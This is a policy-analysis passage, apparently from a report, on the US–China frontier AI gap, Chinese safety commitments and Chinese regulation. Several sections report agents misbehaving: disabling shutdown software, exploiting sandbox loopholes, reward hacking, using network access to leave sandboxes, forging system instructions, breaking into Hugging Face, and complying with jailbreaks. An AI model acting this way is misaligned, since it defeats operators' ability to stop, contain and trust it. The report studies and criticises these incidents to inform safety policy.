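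Chinese models even come first on some tasks. In a November test by the firm A Security, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the vulnerabilities planted in web applications, more than any of the five Google, xAI and OpenAI models tested, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The models ran inside the firm's own four-agent system, which may have supplied planning that a weaker model lacks. The test did not include any Anthropic models.

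| Tester | Model | Skill | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | Best open-weight models | General | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
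| NIST, via Reuters, October | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | About 4 months |

The gap may be growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested in late November that it could reach nine months because of tighter chip rules and better defences against distillation. Claude Fable 5.2 later led Kimi K3.1 Pro by 65 to 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, but some of that lead comes from recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse. The nine-month figure is a projection, and a gap of four to eight months is still better supported.

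Policymakers do not always get even these figures in time. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 model within a week of its release, but the results then sat inside the government for months.

### How followers catch up

A developer that is behind has less to discover than the leader. It already knows that a capability is possible, and it can read published research on how to achieve it. It can also download an open-weight model, study its design and train it further. OpenAI, for example, released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025.

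Better algorithms and data also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained V3.2, released in December 2025, with 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of the 2.1 × 10²⁵ that OpenAI used for the original GPT-4. V3.2 scored 20 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch's index. These savings help a follower reach the leaders' earlier level, but they don't necessarily close the gap, because American developers can make them too.

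Distillation particularly helps developers that are behind. A developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers, without needing the stronger model's weights. If the answers include the stronger model's reasoning, the developer's model can learn how to work through problems as well as their solutions. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed.

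In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If the exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), they would total about 32 billion tokens. Developers pretrain large models on trillions of tokens, so a model could learn valuable skills from exchanges on this scale, but they could not replace the rest of its training.

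Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has also accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model to make Kimi K3. The Decoder suggested that this might explain the model's weak cyber results. A model trained on another model's answers could well learn the other model's ordinary skills but miss those it rarely displays. But tuning for popular benchmarks or a lack of cyber training would produce the same pattern, so the results do not prove distillation. Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress.

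Anthropic can see its own account records, but outsiders mostly have to trust its description of them. Even if Anthropic is right about every account, we can't work out from the number of exchanges how many months of progress Chinese developers gained. If those developers slowed down now that American companies guard their models better, that would be some evidence that the exchanges had helped them. Anthropic described stronger defences in October, and American developers increasingly hide their models' reasoning. But Washington tightened access to chips at almost the same time, so it would be hard to tell which change had caused a slowdown.

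### What could the lead pay for?

Amodei wants "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities. If Chinese developers keep their pace, American developers with a six-month lead could stop completely for six months before the Chinese caught up. They could instead work at half speed for a year, but they would make six months of progress in that time, so the frontier would still be delayed by six months. With a lead of four to eight months, they could gain between a sixth and two thirds of the extra time Amodei wants.

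This changes if Chinese progress depends on American progress. Let *L* be the lead in months and *d* the share of Chinese progress that would disappear if the Americans stopped. A pause of *P* months then costs *P*(1 − *d*) months of lead, so the longest affordable pause is *L*/(1 − *d*):

| Lead | *d* = 0 | *d* = 0.25 | *d* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 5.3 months | 8 months |
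| 6 months | 6 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| 8 months | 8 months | 10.7 months | 16 months |

If half of Chinese progress came from copying, a six-month lead would last through a one-year pause. For the lead to last two years, *d*, the share of progress that comes from copying, would have to be 0.75. The evidence on distillation is far too weak to determine *d*, and even if *d* is high, the lead would not last as long as the table implies. Chinese developers could keep learning from the American models already on sale, so their progress would slow mainly towards the end of the pause.

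A cautious government would not plan a pause that uses its whole estimated lead, because the estimate may be too high. If the government thinks the lead is eight months but it is actually four, even a six-month pause would leave American developers two months behind.

A lead of this size is long enough for measures that take weeks or a few months, but not for a year or two of safety research. How much a measure reduces the lead depends largely on whether its delays accumulate. Suppose that American companies test each finished model for three months before release but keep building the next one. Every release comes three months later than it would have, so the public lead shrinks by three months once and then stays the same. If they instead halt all development for two weeks before each of four models a year, they lose about two months of their lead every year. The lead doesn't shrink if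 Chinese developers take the same precaution, and Z.ai did delay GLM-5.3 by two weeks for safety testing.

AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare by using the strongest closed models to fix weaknesses before open models with similar skills and fewer safeguards arrive. If American companies use their lead to slow down, defenders get less of that time.

### Are Chinese models advanced enough to be dangerous?

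Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, has questioned whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to encounter the risks American developers describe. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they can "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged the need for balance. Catherine Thorbecke, who quotes him in The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, thinks speeding up is the wrong answer for both countries.

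Xu has a point about incentives. A developer that has never seen its own agents break into another company has less reason to take precautions against it, and may suspect that an American rival's warning is meant to slow it down. But his remedy is bad. Developers who take the danger seriously only once they are close to it will have less time to respond, and more to lose by stopping because their models will be stronger.

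The premise is also already doubtful. Kimi K3 has got around a test sandbox, and a recent DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". Reuters counted at least 20 studies and evaluations in which agents running on Chinese models were deceptive, concealed failures or tried to get around restrictions, though it found no evidence that any agent had escaped its operators' control. If the lag is four to eight months, Chinese developers will soon have models as capable as those behind the American incidents of July 2026. Detailed American reports of what went wrong could give them a reason to prepare before then, without reducing the American lead much.

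## What have Chinese developers promised, and what do they do?

Most of China's leading AI developers have signed voluntary safety commitments, but only three have promised to abandon a model if they cannot make it safe enough. Those three joined the international commitments announced in Seoul in 2024. Many more Chinese companies signed a domestic version, which does not include that promise. Chinese developers publish few safety results for their models, so outsiders can rarely tell whether they keep their promises.

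### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed, and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese one. The organisers had approached other Chinese companies beforehand, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025). MLex (2025) reported that two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined on 7 February 2025, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic. That brought the total to 20 signatories, three of them Chinese.

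In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), copied in AGORA's online archive of AI policies, each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable and explain how the company would keep its models below that level. If no safeguard could do that, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

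MiniMax and 01.AI signed three days before the Paris summit, so they had almost no chance of meeting the deadline. Zhipu, which the US put on its Entity List a month before the summit, had almost nine months to meet it. In October 2025, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy.

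METR's 2025 list of published safety policies includes nine of the eleven American signatories (all but IBM and Inflection AI), three of the six from other countries, and none of the three from China. The comparison is rough because METR may not count every document that a company would call a safety framework, but the Chinese record is clearly worse.

### The Chinese commitments

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, which the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated think tank, organised through an industry alliance. The signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and ByteDance's cloud business, as well as all three Chinese companies in the Seoul group. Moonshot and StepFun, two other model developers, signed neither set of commitments, though StepFun's co-founder Zhu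 Yibo later signed a statement by Chinese and foreign experts calling for verifiable red lines on AI behaviour.

Singer argues that the Chinese text closely resembles the Seoul one and that Seoul probably inspired it. In his view, China often adopts an international idea by first launching a domestic version in its own political language. The resemblance is real, but the texts differ most in the clauses that matter for severe risks, as AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) makes clear:

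| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave) | By company staff and outsiders, for severe and novel threats | Before each release or update, with priority for reasoning, reliability and performance in fields such as healthcare and finance |
| Thresholds | Define intolerable risk, explain the choice, and monitor how close models come to it | Define "realistic" risk baselines |
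| Transparency | Publish a safety framework, report on how the company applies it, and share more with governments | Disclose safety measures, and tell the public about a model's abilities, limits and potential risks |
| Duty to stop | Do not develop or deploy a model if safeguards cannot keep its risks below the threshold | None |

The Chinese text is broader in some respects. It covers ordinary models as well as frontier ones, and it includes a commitment to "appropriate" safety measures when a company releases a model openly. The Seoul text does not mention open release.

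But a Chinese company does not have to publish its risk baseline, and the commitments do not specify what should happen if a model exceeds it. Suppose a developer discovers before release that its new model gives useful help with making a pathogen. The Seoul text requires the developer to reduce the risk below a threshold it has already announced or hold the model back. Under the Chinese text, the developer should take measures against the risk, but it can release the model even if they don't work.

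The Seoul duty has its own weakness, which is that each company chooses its threshold and judges whether its model has crossed it. A company that wants to avoid stopping can set the threshold very high, though it must do so publicly and give its reasons.

CAICT published a revised Chinese version at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. The bilingual text on Secrss, a Chinese cybersecurity site, adds promises to assess how people might misuse AI in "high-risk scenarios" and to cooperate internationally, but it still includes no duty to stop. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* notes that the first five commitments stayed the same and that the new text does not define the frontier risks it refers to.

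The revision also dropped the 2024 request that companies study "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and in robots and other physical systems. The 2025 text mentions neither agents nor loss of control. It concentrates on misuse by people, although a year later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone asking them to.

Five more companies signed, including the phone makers Honor and Vivo and the telecoms company ZTE. None of the leading developers that had stayed out joined them. AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek was missing from this second round, but Concordia AI describes the five as joining the original 17 on the organisers' website, so DeepSeek probably did not withdraw. The website also summarised 43 ways in which signatories were carrying out the commitments. Concordia AI found these summaries too generic to reveal much about any one company.

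### A Chinese framework with red lines

China does have a detailed framework of the kind that the Seoul text requires, but a research laboratory wrote it. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI in July 2025, as guidance for developers of general-purpose models. It covers seven areas:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical risks
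- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research and development that escapes human control
- deception and scheming
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

AI45Lab, the laboratory's safety centre, says it tests for biological and chemical risks by checking whether a model can find and correct mistakes in laboratory procedures. To test for scheming, it looks for dishonesty under pressure and for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

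Under the framework, a developer assesses where people will use a model, who or what might cause harm with it, and which of its abilities would make the harm possible. The framework sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line to mark an intolerable risk. A model between the lines needs stronger safeguards and a more restricted release. If a model crosses a red line, its developer should suspend development or deployment, the step missing from the industry commitments.

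The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, bases this on what he calls the 45-degree law. On a graph of safety against capability, progress should follow a 45-degree line, with each gain in capability matched by an equal gain in safety. Because there is no common unit for the two, developers cannot use the law to decide when to stop and have to rely on the red and yellow lines for that.

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the laboratory applied the framework to 18 Chinese and foreign models. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and the laboratory could not rule out that most had also crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. Liu, Yu and colleagues published an updated assessment under the same title in February 2026. AI Frontiers reports that the laboratory used testing software from Britain's AI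 Security Institute, which should make it easier for British and Chinese testers to compare results.

These tests do not bind the companies whose models the laboratory examined. Most of the models were already in use, so even a red result would have come too late to prevent their release. China's main commercial developers also show little sign of applying the framework themselves. A December 2025 review by the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, found that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no public safety framework, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*. Z.ai had indicated that it was working on a plan for existential risk.

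### How much do Chinese developers publish?

SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, tried to measure this in an October 2026 study. It collected 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. Of these, 741 were for use in products and 116 were for research. For each release, it searched model cards (documents that describe a model), launch notes and technical reports for safety results, according to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026).

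A result counted if it gave a number or a substantive finding about a particular model. It could concern harmful outputs, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities or resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). General statements that a company had tested its model or trained it to be safe did not count.

The Indian Express reports that only 31 releases, or 3.6 per cent, had a published safety result. For nine of them, or 1.1 per cent of all releases, the result was available at or before launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. For the remaining 13, the companies presumably made a statement too vague to count.

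The 3.6 per cent figure makes Chinese developers look more careless than they may be. SemiAnalysis counted each size and version of a model separately, so a company that publishes thorough tests of its flagship and releases nine smaller versions alongside it scores one out of ten. The count also goes back to 2021, before ChatGPT's release, when models were much weaker. A company that tests every model but keeps the results private scores zero. SemiAnalysis warned against using the figures to rank the companies' safety.

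It also did not produce a comparable figure for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish safety reports for some of their major models, but American companies also release minor versions without one, so it would be wrong to compare the 3.6 per cent with an assumed American rate of 100 per cent.

The study also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests of dangerous capabilities that covered cyberattack, biological risk and loss of control. These are the severe risks that China's own safety framework describes. The problem of minor versions doesn't affect this finding, because reports on a few flagship models would have been enough to change it.

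None of this proves that companies broke the Chinese commitments. Seven of the nine had signed them, counting ByteDance through its cloud business. The signatories promised to test their models before release and to inform the public about potential risks, but not to publish the test results. DeepSeek says it conducts safety assessments and red-teaming throughout development, according to Mint. It also advises users to limit what agents may do and to require human approval for significant actions. Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 suggests that at least some private testing affects decisions.

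### What have outside tests found?

Outsiders can test a Chinese model once it is available. The British and American government tests described earlier mostly measured how well the models could hack. Safety tests examine how a model behaves, such as whether it refuses a dangerous request or obeys an instruction to stop.

In 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8 per cent for American models. CAISI belongs to a government that wants American models to win customers, but the gap is too wide for small choices in the method to explain. R1-0528 is also now more than a year old.

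Chinese testers have found problems too. In July 2025 CAICT published ratings of 15 models: two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen series and four from Z.ai's GLM series. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT rated one model a "controllable" risk, three low and nine medium, which leaves two outside those categories. CAICT published most of its results without naming the models. This may have made companies more willing to take part, but it means customers cannot avoid the worst models and the public cannot see which companies improve.

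Fangcun AI, an independent group in Beijing whose core members come from Tsinghua University, does name the model it tests. In October 2026 it ran 34 evaluations of how DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 behaves as an agent. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model did better than earlier V4 models in several of them, including tests of blackmail and of access to dangerous tools. But when the model was warned that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests. When the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it disabled the software in only 2 per cent.

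The difference suggests that the model was mainly trying to finish its task and usually allowed shutdown when told that it took priority. This is better than resisting regardless of instructions, but it is still a serious fault, because safety should not depend on every user remembering to include that instruction. In another test, the model stopped a different agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

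Fangcun used DeepSeek's public service and received no money or special access from the company, so its findings are independent. But it could test the model only in the form DeepSeek sold. It also warned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it might behave differently, and possibly worse, in normal use.

Mint reported that Moonshot began a review after researchers got its Kimi agents to explain how to carry out assassinations and produce biological weapons. The Korea Times reported that its Kimi K3 model also exploited a loophole in a test sandbox.

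### What do developers admit about their own agents?

Chinese developers sometimes disclose more in technical papers about training than in formal safety reports. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reviewed the papers published in 2026 for disclosures about misbehaving agents. All the developers were struggling with reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task without doing it as intended. For instance, an agent that is supposed to solve a programming problem might look up the answer online.

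Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek all reported agents that had used network access from inside their sandboxes to search for answers. Moonshot wrote that Kimi K3 had sometimes crashed its systems during training, because more capable agents "explore more aggressively". DeepSeek disclosed the most, including that its model had tried to forge official system instructions and had brought down internal systems.

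Alibaba went further, comparing its own model with its competitors' in a September paper. It found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most inclined to try to leave the sandbox for answers, ahead of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 also tried. Because Alibaba sells a competing model, others should repeat the test before anyone relies on the ranking. The study did not measure whether the attempts succeeded.

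None of the papers described an agent that had broken out of a properly secured sandbox or damaged another organisation's systems, and Colville found no evidence from outside testers that either had happened. That is reassuring only if developers would disclose such an incident. MiniMax, for example, has written about reward hacking in mathematical proofs, but not about whether its agents try to leave their sandboxes.

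OpenAI was not the first to reveal the Hugging Face break-in either; the public learned of it from Hugging Face, the victim. Neither country has a general rule requiring developers to tell the public about such incidents. China does require companies to report serious ones to the authorities, so Beijing might know about an incident long before anyone abroad does. Colville doubts that a Chinese victim would be as free to speak out, given that China has published much less about emergencies under Xi.

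Z.ai's experience supports that doubt to some extent. The company kept a public list of software vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found, and said all of them were already public. It later took the list down, and its website now says it will publish future findings through state vulnerability databases. Colville concludes that even a company that wants to be open depends on the government's permission. There is good reason to control such a list, because attackers can exploit a vulnerability until it is repaired, but less so if the vulnerabilities were already public. Foreign researchers have lost a simple way to follow what one of China's strongest hacking models can do.

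### How do American developers compare?

The leading American developers do better on most public measures, though not by a wide margin. In the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 review, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud all scored in the D range, but no company scored above the C range. Every company did very badly on plans for controlling superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) again ranked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind highest. Elon Musk's xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and France's Mistral came last.

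These grades depend partly on openness, so a company that tests carefully but reports only to its regulator will score worse than one that publishes everything, even if their models are equally safe. But the December reviewers gave Chinese companies credit for state rules on labelling AI content and reporting incidents, which made them more accountable than Western companies on some indicators.

American companies have also weakened the most important promise here, the duty to stop. The Seoul text makes no exception for competition, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's current policies both do. Neither policy clearly breaches the Seoul commitments, which allow companies to change their approach if they publicly explain why. But a duty to stop is much weaker if a company can drop it when stopping would put it at a competitive disadvantage.

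Outsiders could notice these changes because Anthropic and OpenAI had published their policies. Z.ai made the same promise in Seoul, but as of December 2025 it had not published a threshold to judge it by. Its record could therefore look more consistent than Anthropic's simply because it had committed to less in writing.

Companies' actions under pressure are better evidence than their written commitments, though there are fewer examples. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their work in 2026 after their own systems had alarmed them, losing weeks even though no law required them to stop. Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3 was shorter and affected only one release, but it was a similar decision by a company with strong competitors at home and abroad.

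## What does the Chinese government require, and how does it see calls to slow down?

Chinese law imposes some duties on developers beyond their voluntary safety pledges. A company must register a chatbot before offering it to the public and report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities. No binding rule yet places extra requirements on developers of more capable models. The government addresses the most severe risks mainly through nonbinding guidance.

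| Document | Status | What brings a developer under it |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules, 2023 | Binding | Offering a service to the public in mainland China |
| Incident-reporting rules, 2025 | Binding | A cybersecurity incident that does enough harm |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026 | Guidance | Developing or using any kind of AI |
| Policy on AI agents, May 2026 | Government policy | Developing agents |
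| Agent safety standard | In drafting; mandatory once in force | Not yet settled |

### The binding rules

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Under them, a service offered to the public that could influence opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the CAC, the internet regulator. Regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules.

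The assessment is mostly about content. In a 2024 technical document, TC260 told developers to write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from incitement to overthrow the state to discrimination and leaks of trade secrets. Assessors sample the model's answers, and at least 90 per cent must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. These tests could catch a model that readily explains how to make a weapon, if the questions include that topic. They would not measure how much help a determined expert could get from the model, or what the model would do as an agent.

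The measures also exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal exercise, and a Chinese developer could run a similar exercise without registering anything under these rules.

The duty to report incidents dates from November 2025. An operator of critical infrastructure has one hour to report a serious incident, and most other companies have four. The rules grade incidents by damage, such as the number of people whose data leaks or the money lost, so a developer that caught its AI agents trying to escape before they had harmed anything would probably have nothing to report. The rules do not require anyone to inform the public.

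China also revised its Cybersecurity Law in 2025 to mention AI. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, the revision created no new binding obligations for AI developers. It followed the government's practice of adding AI provisions to existing laws instead of passing a single AI law. That practice may change. Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was accelerating its research into broader AI legislation, The Straits Times reported. But such research can go on for years without producing a law.

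### How voluntary is the safety framework?

TC260 published the third edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. The framework is not legally binding, but it has official backing. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the committee worked on it with companies and state research bodies, including one of the CAC's technical centres.

In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said that regulators may nevertheless use the framework as a benchmark when they supervise companies. The 2024 test document was not a law either, but companies had to take it seriously because they needed the regulator's approval to launch a chatbot. Companies need no similar approval from the CAC while they are still training a model, so the framework has less force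 at that stage.

The framework says that the first priority is to promote AI innovation and development. TC260 wants regulators to give new technology room for mistakes through supervised trials, known as regulatory sandboxes. It also wants prompt measures against risks to human survival, and work on shared rules for catastrophic AI risks. The framework's principles do not set a level of danger at which a developer must stop.

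Officials admit they cannot yet check everything the framework covers. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a system that combines companies' own assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. But Wang Zhiwei, from the CAC's data and technology centre, says in the same report that China still lacks regular professional testing of models' safety guardrails, of training data for contamination, and of open-source components for backdoors.

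State-linked testing has sometimes focused on more ordinary faults. ChinAI, a newsletter of translations from Chinese, notes that CAICT's safety benchmark includes topics such as "Appeal for power", but that the May 2025 update reported only on hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up. Hallucination matters to customers, but the results did not help in judging whether a model might resist its operators.

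### What does China mean by loss of control?

Each edition of the framework has treated loss of control more seriously. The first, in 2024, said only that it could not rule out a future AI that became self-aware and competed with humans for control.

The 2025 edition added that a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence might come first. It also made "trusted application, preventing loss of control" one of its governing principles. A later commentary on the CAC's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival, according to CNA. China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called the change a "major leap" in governance logic because the main aim was now to keep the technology under human control.

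The 2026 edition cites reports of real incidents and says that AI has begun to improve itself. Zheng Nanning, who had briefed China's Politburo on AI, warned about loss of control through self-improvement at the World AI Conference in July 2025, according to Concordia AI. The concern appeared in the framework 14 months later. Ideas from Chinese safety researchers can reach official documents fairly quickly, though this timing does not prove that Zheng caused the change.

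The new edition also puts more emphasis on agents. Its principle on loss of control now specifically mentions their behaviour, and calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. TC260 had already published emergency response guidelines in September 2025 that explain how to classify, grade and respond to AI security incidents, but AI Safety in China notes that they do not explicitly address frontier risks.

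Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of AI loss of control in Chinese writing. It says the term can mean that a system stops working according to its rules or people's wishes, or that people lose the ability to operate and manage it. An agent that deletes the wrong files is out of control in the first sense, even if its owner can still switch it off. Amodei's fear of a swarm taking over the internet involves the second.

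Rules are easier to write for the first kind of failure, so the new emphasis on agents may produce useful law sooner. It could also lead regulators to treat loss of control as just an ordinary product safety issue, though the framework's examples of models resisting shutdown and deceiving testers suggest that this has not happened so far.

### New rules for agents

In May 2026, the CAC, the state economic planner and the industry ministry issued a joint policy on agents. They list "operational loss of control" as a security risk and tell developers to get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. Under the policy, users should know what an agent has decided on its own and keep the final say. CNA calls these measures rules. They address the right problem, but a duty to improve is hard to enforce without a minimum standard.

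China is drafting a mandatory national standard for AI agents. Chinese law forbids companies to sell products or provide services that do not meet a mandatory national standard, so a developer could not lawfully offer an agent in China if it failed. According to Brian Tse of Concordia AI, the agent standard would be the first of its kind in the world.

The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that TC260 listed agent safety among its priorities for 2026, and that Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs a group working on AI safety standards. His laboratory co-wrote the framework whose red lines Chinese companies have so far shown little sign of applying. At the group's first meeting, in March, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to explore recognising each other's test results. He is well placed to bring red lines into national standards,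 though his deputies come from bodies with other interests, including a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

An appendix to the 2026 framework suggests what the agent standard might require. According to a commentary in the Korean outlet OhmyNews, each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs. A person should approve high-risk operations. When an agent is no longer in use, its owner should withdraw its credentials and stop any processes it has left running.

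These are sensible precautions for a company that gives an agent access to its email or payment systems. They would do less against a capable agent that tries to bypass them, because permissions and approvals work only if the agent cannot get around the software that enforces them. OpenAI's agents, for example, entered Hugging Face without permission.

The framework's system for grading risk is the closest thing to a capability threshold. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that the 2025 edition introduced five levels, from low to extremely serious. A model's level depends on where it is used, how intelligent it is and how many people use it, and the 2026 edition keeps these criteria. They make sense for deployed systems, since a mediocre model that helps to run a power station may deserve more scrutiny than a much more capable one used for low-risk tasks.

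The Chinese grades are less suited to a new frontier model that its developer has not yet released. Such a model has few users and no fixed purpose, so only its intelligence could earn it a high grade. Western developers' frameworks, by contrast, usually name particular dangerous abilities to test for before release. The Chinese grades are also guidance, so a high grade does not by itself create a legal duty.

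### The China AI Safety and Development Association

In February 2025, Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they describe as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the US and other countries. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science; and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet.

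The association is a network of existing institutions (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*). It represents China in international discussions and advises the government. It is less of a regulator or testing body than its name and list of foreign counterparts suggest. As of June 2025 it did not appear to be set up to test frontier models itself, and it is unclear whether it has since taken on that role. CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory do test models, so China has the expertise.

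The network structure is politically useful because the government does not have to choose one institution over the others, but foreign officials cannot easily tell whom the network speaks for. Its leaders have credibly claimed government support, according to Singer and colleagues, but the exact relationship is unclear. Singer and colleagues think Beijing supports the network mainly because it wants to take part in international discussions.

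The association can still be useful for that purpose, because Fu, Yao and Xue have access to senior officials and appear genuinely worried about catastrophic risks. It also gives American and British experts people to talk to outside the United Nations. But it cannot order DeepSeek to hand over a model or delay a release, so any promise about what Chinese companies will do has to come from the government or the companies themselves.

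### Beijing's answer to the calls for a slowdown

The Chinese press was hostile when Amodei called for slower development in September 2026 and the heads of OpenAI and xAI endorsed the idea. China Daily called the proposal a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance and compared it to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Global Times, a more nationalist state newspaper, called it a "Cold War playbook" and said the real aim was to hold back Chinese AI and shut China out of governing the technology.

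The Foreign Ministry was also critical at first. On 14 September its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", CNA reported. A day later he sounded more conciliatory, saying that AI's rapid development made it all the more important to strengthen safeguards promptly and prevent AI "from getting out of control". He added that "no single country or enterprise" could find effective solutions alone, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

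The club comparison is partly fair, because Amodei's plan leaves China until last and the chip controls he wants would hold back Chinese developers whatever his motives. The charge that safety is only a pretext is less convincing, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses in 2026 would be odd for companies that cared only about staying ahead. However, the pauses whose length is known were short compared with the companies' lead.

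Global Times also argued that excluding China would increase the costs of trial and error and the risk that somebody would lose control of AI. Chinese developers who cannot learn from American accidents are indeed more likely to repeat them. But explaining how an agent failed does not require sharing the chips or the model, so the argument supports exchanging safety information more strongly than it supports lifting restrictions.

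In these statements, the ministry and the newspapers neither proposed nor ruled out a limit on the pace of frontier AI. They objected mostly to who would set the rules and whom the rules would hold back. An agreement that treated both countries equally would address some of their objections, but Beijing might still decline to slow down.

China relies on duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. It has not proposed anything like the independent evaluators that Amodei proposed placing inside companies. Some of China's measures could serve the same purpose if the testers had enough access and published what they found.

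### What does China propose instead?

Beijing wants the United Nations to play the main role in governing AI. In November 2025, a programme of the World Internet Conference, which China hosts, published a report proposing a UN-centred framework for managing frontier risks, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The newsletter also describes a central government white paper that warned about the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals. It appears to be the first policy document directly from the central government to highlight that danger.

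China also promotes a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. TC260's latest framework names it as a platform for coordinating countries' AI strategies, rules and technical standards. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world, at the World AI Conference in July 2026.

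Open-weight models are a large part of what China can offer these countries. A government or company can adapt an open model to local languages, and no foreign supplier can switch it off. This is a benefit, especially after Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with American export controls. But TC260 itself considers the safeguards of open models unreliable. The more China's diplomacy relies on open models, the more China would lose by agreeing to keep the most dangerous ones closed.

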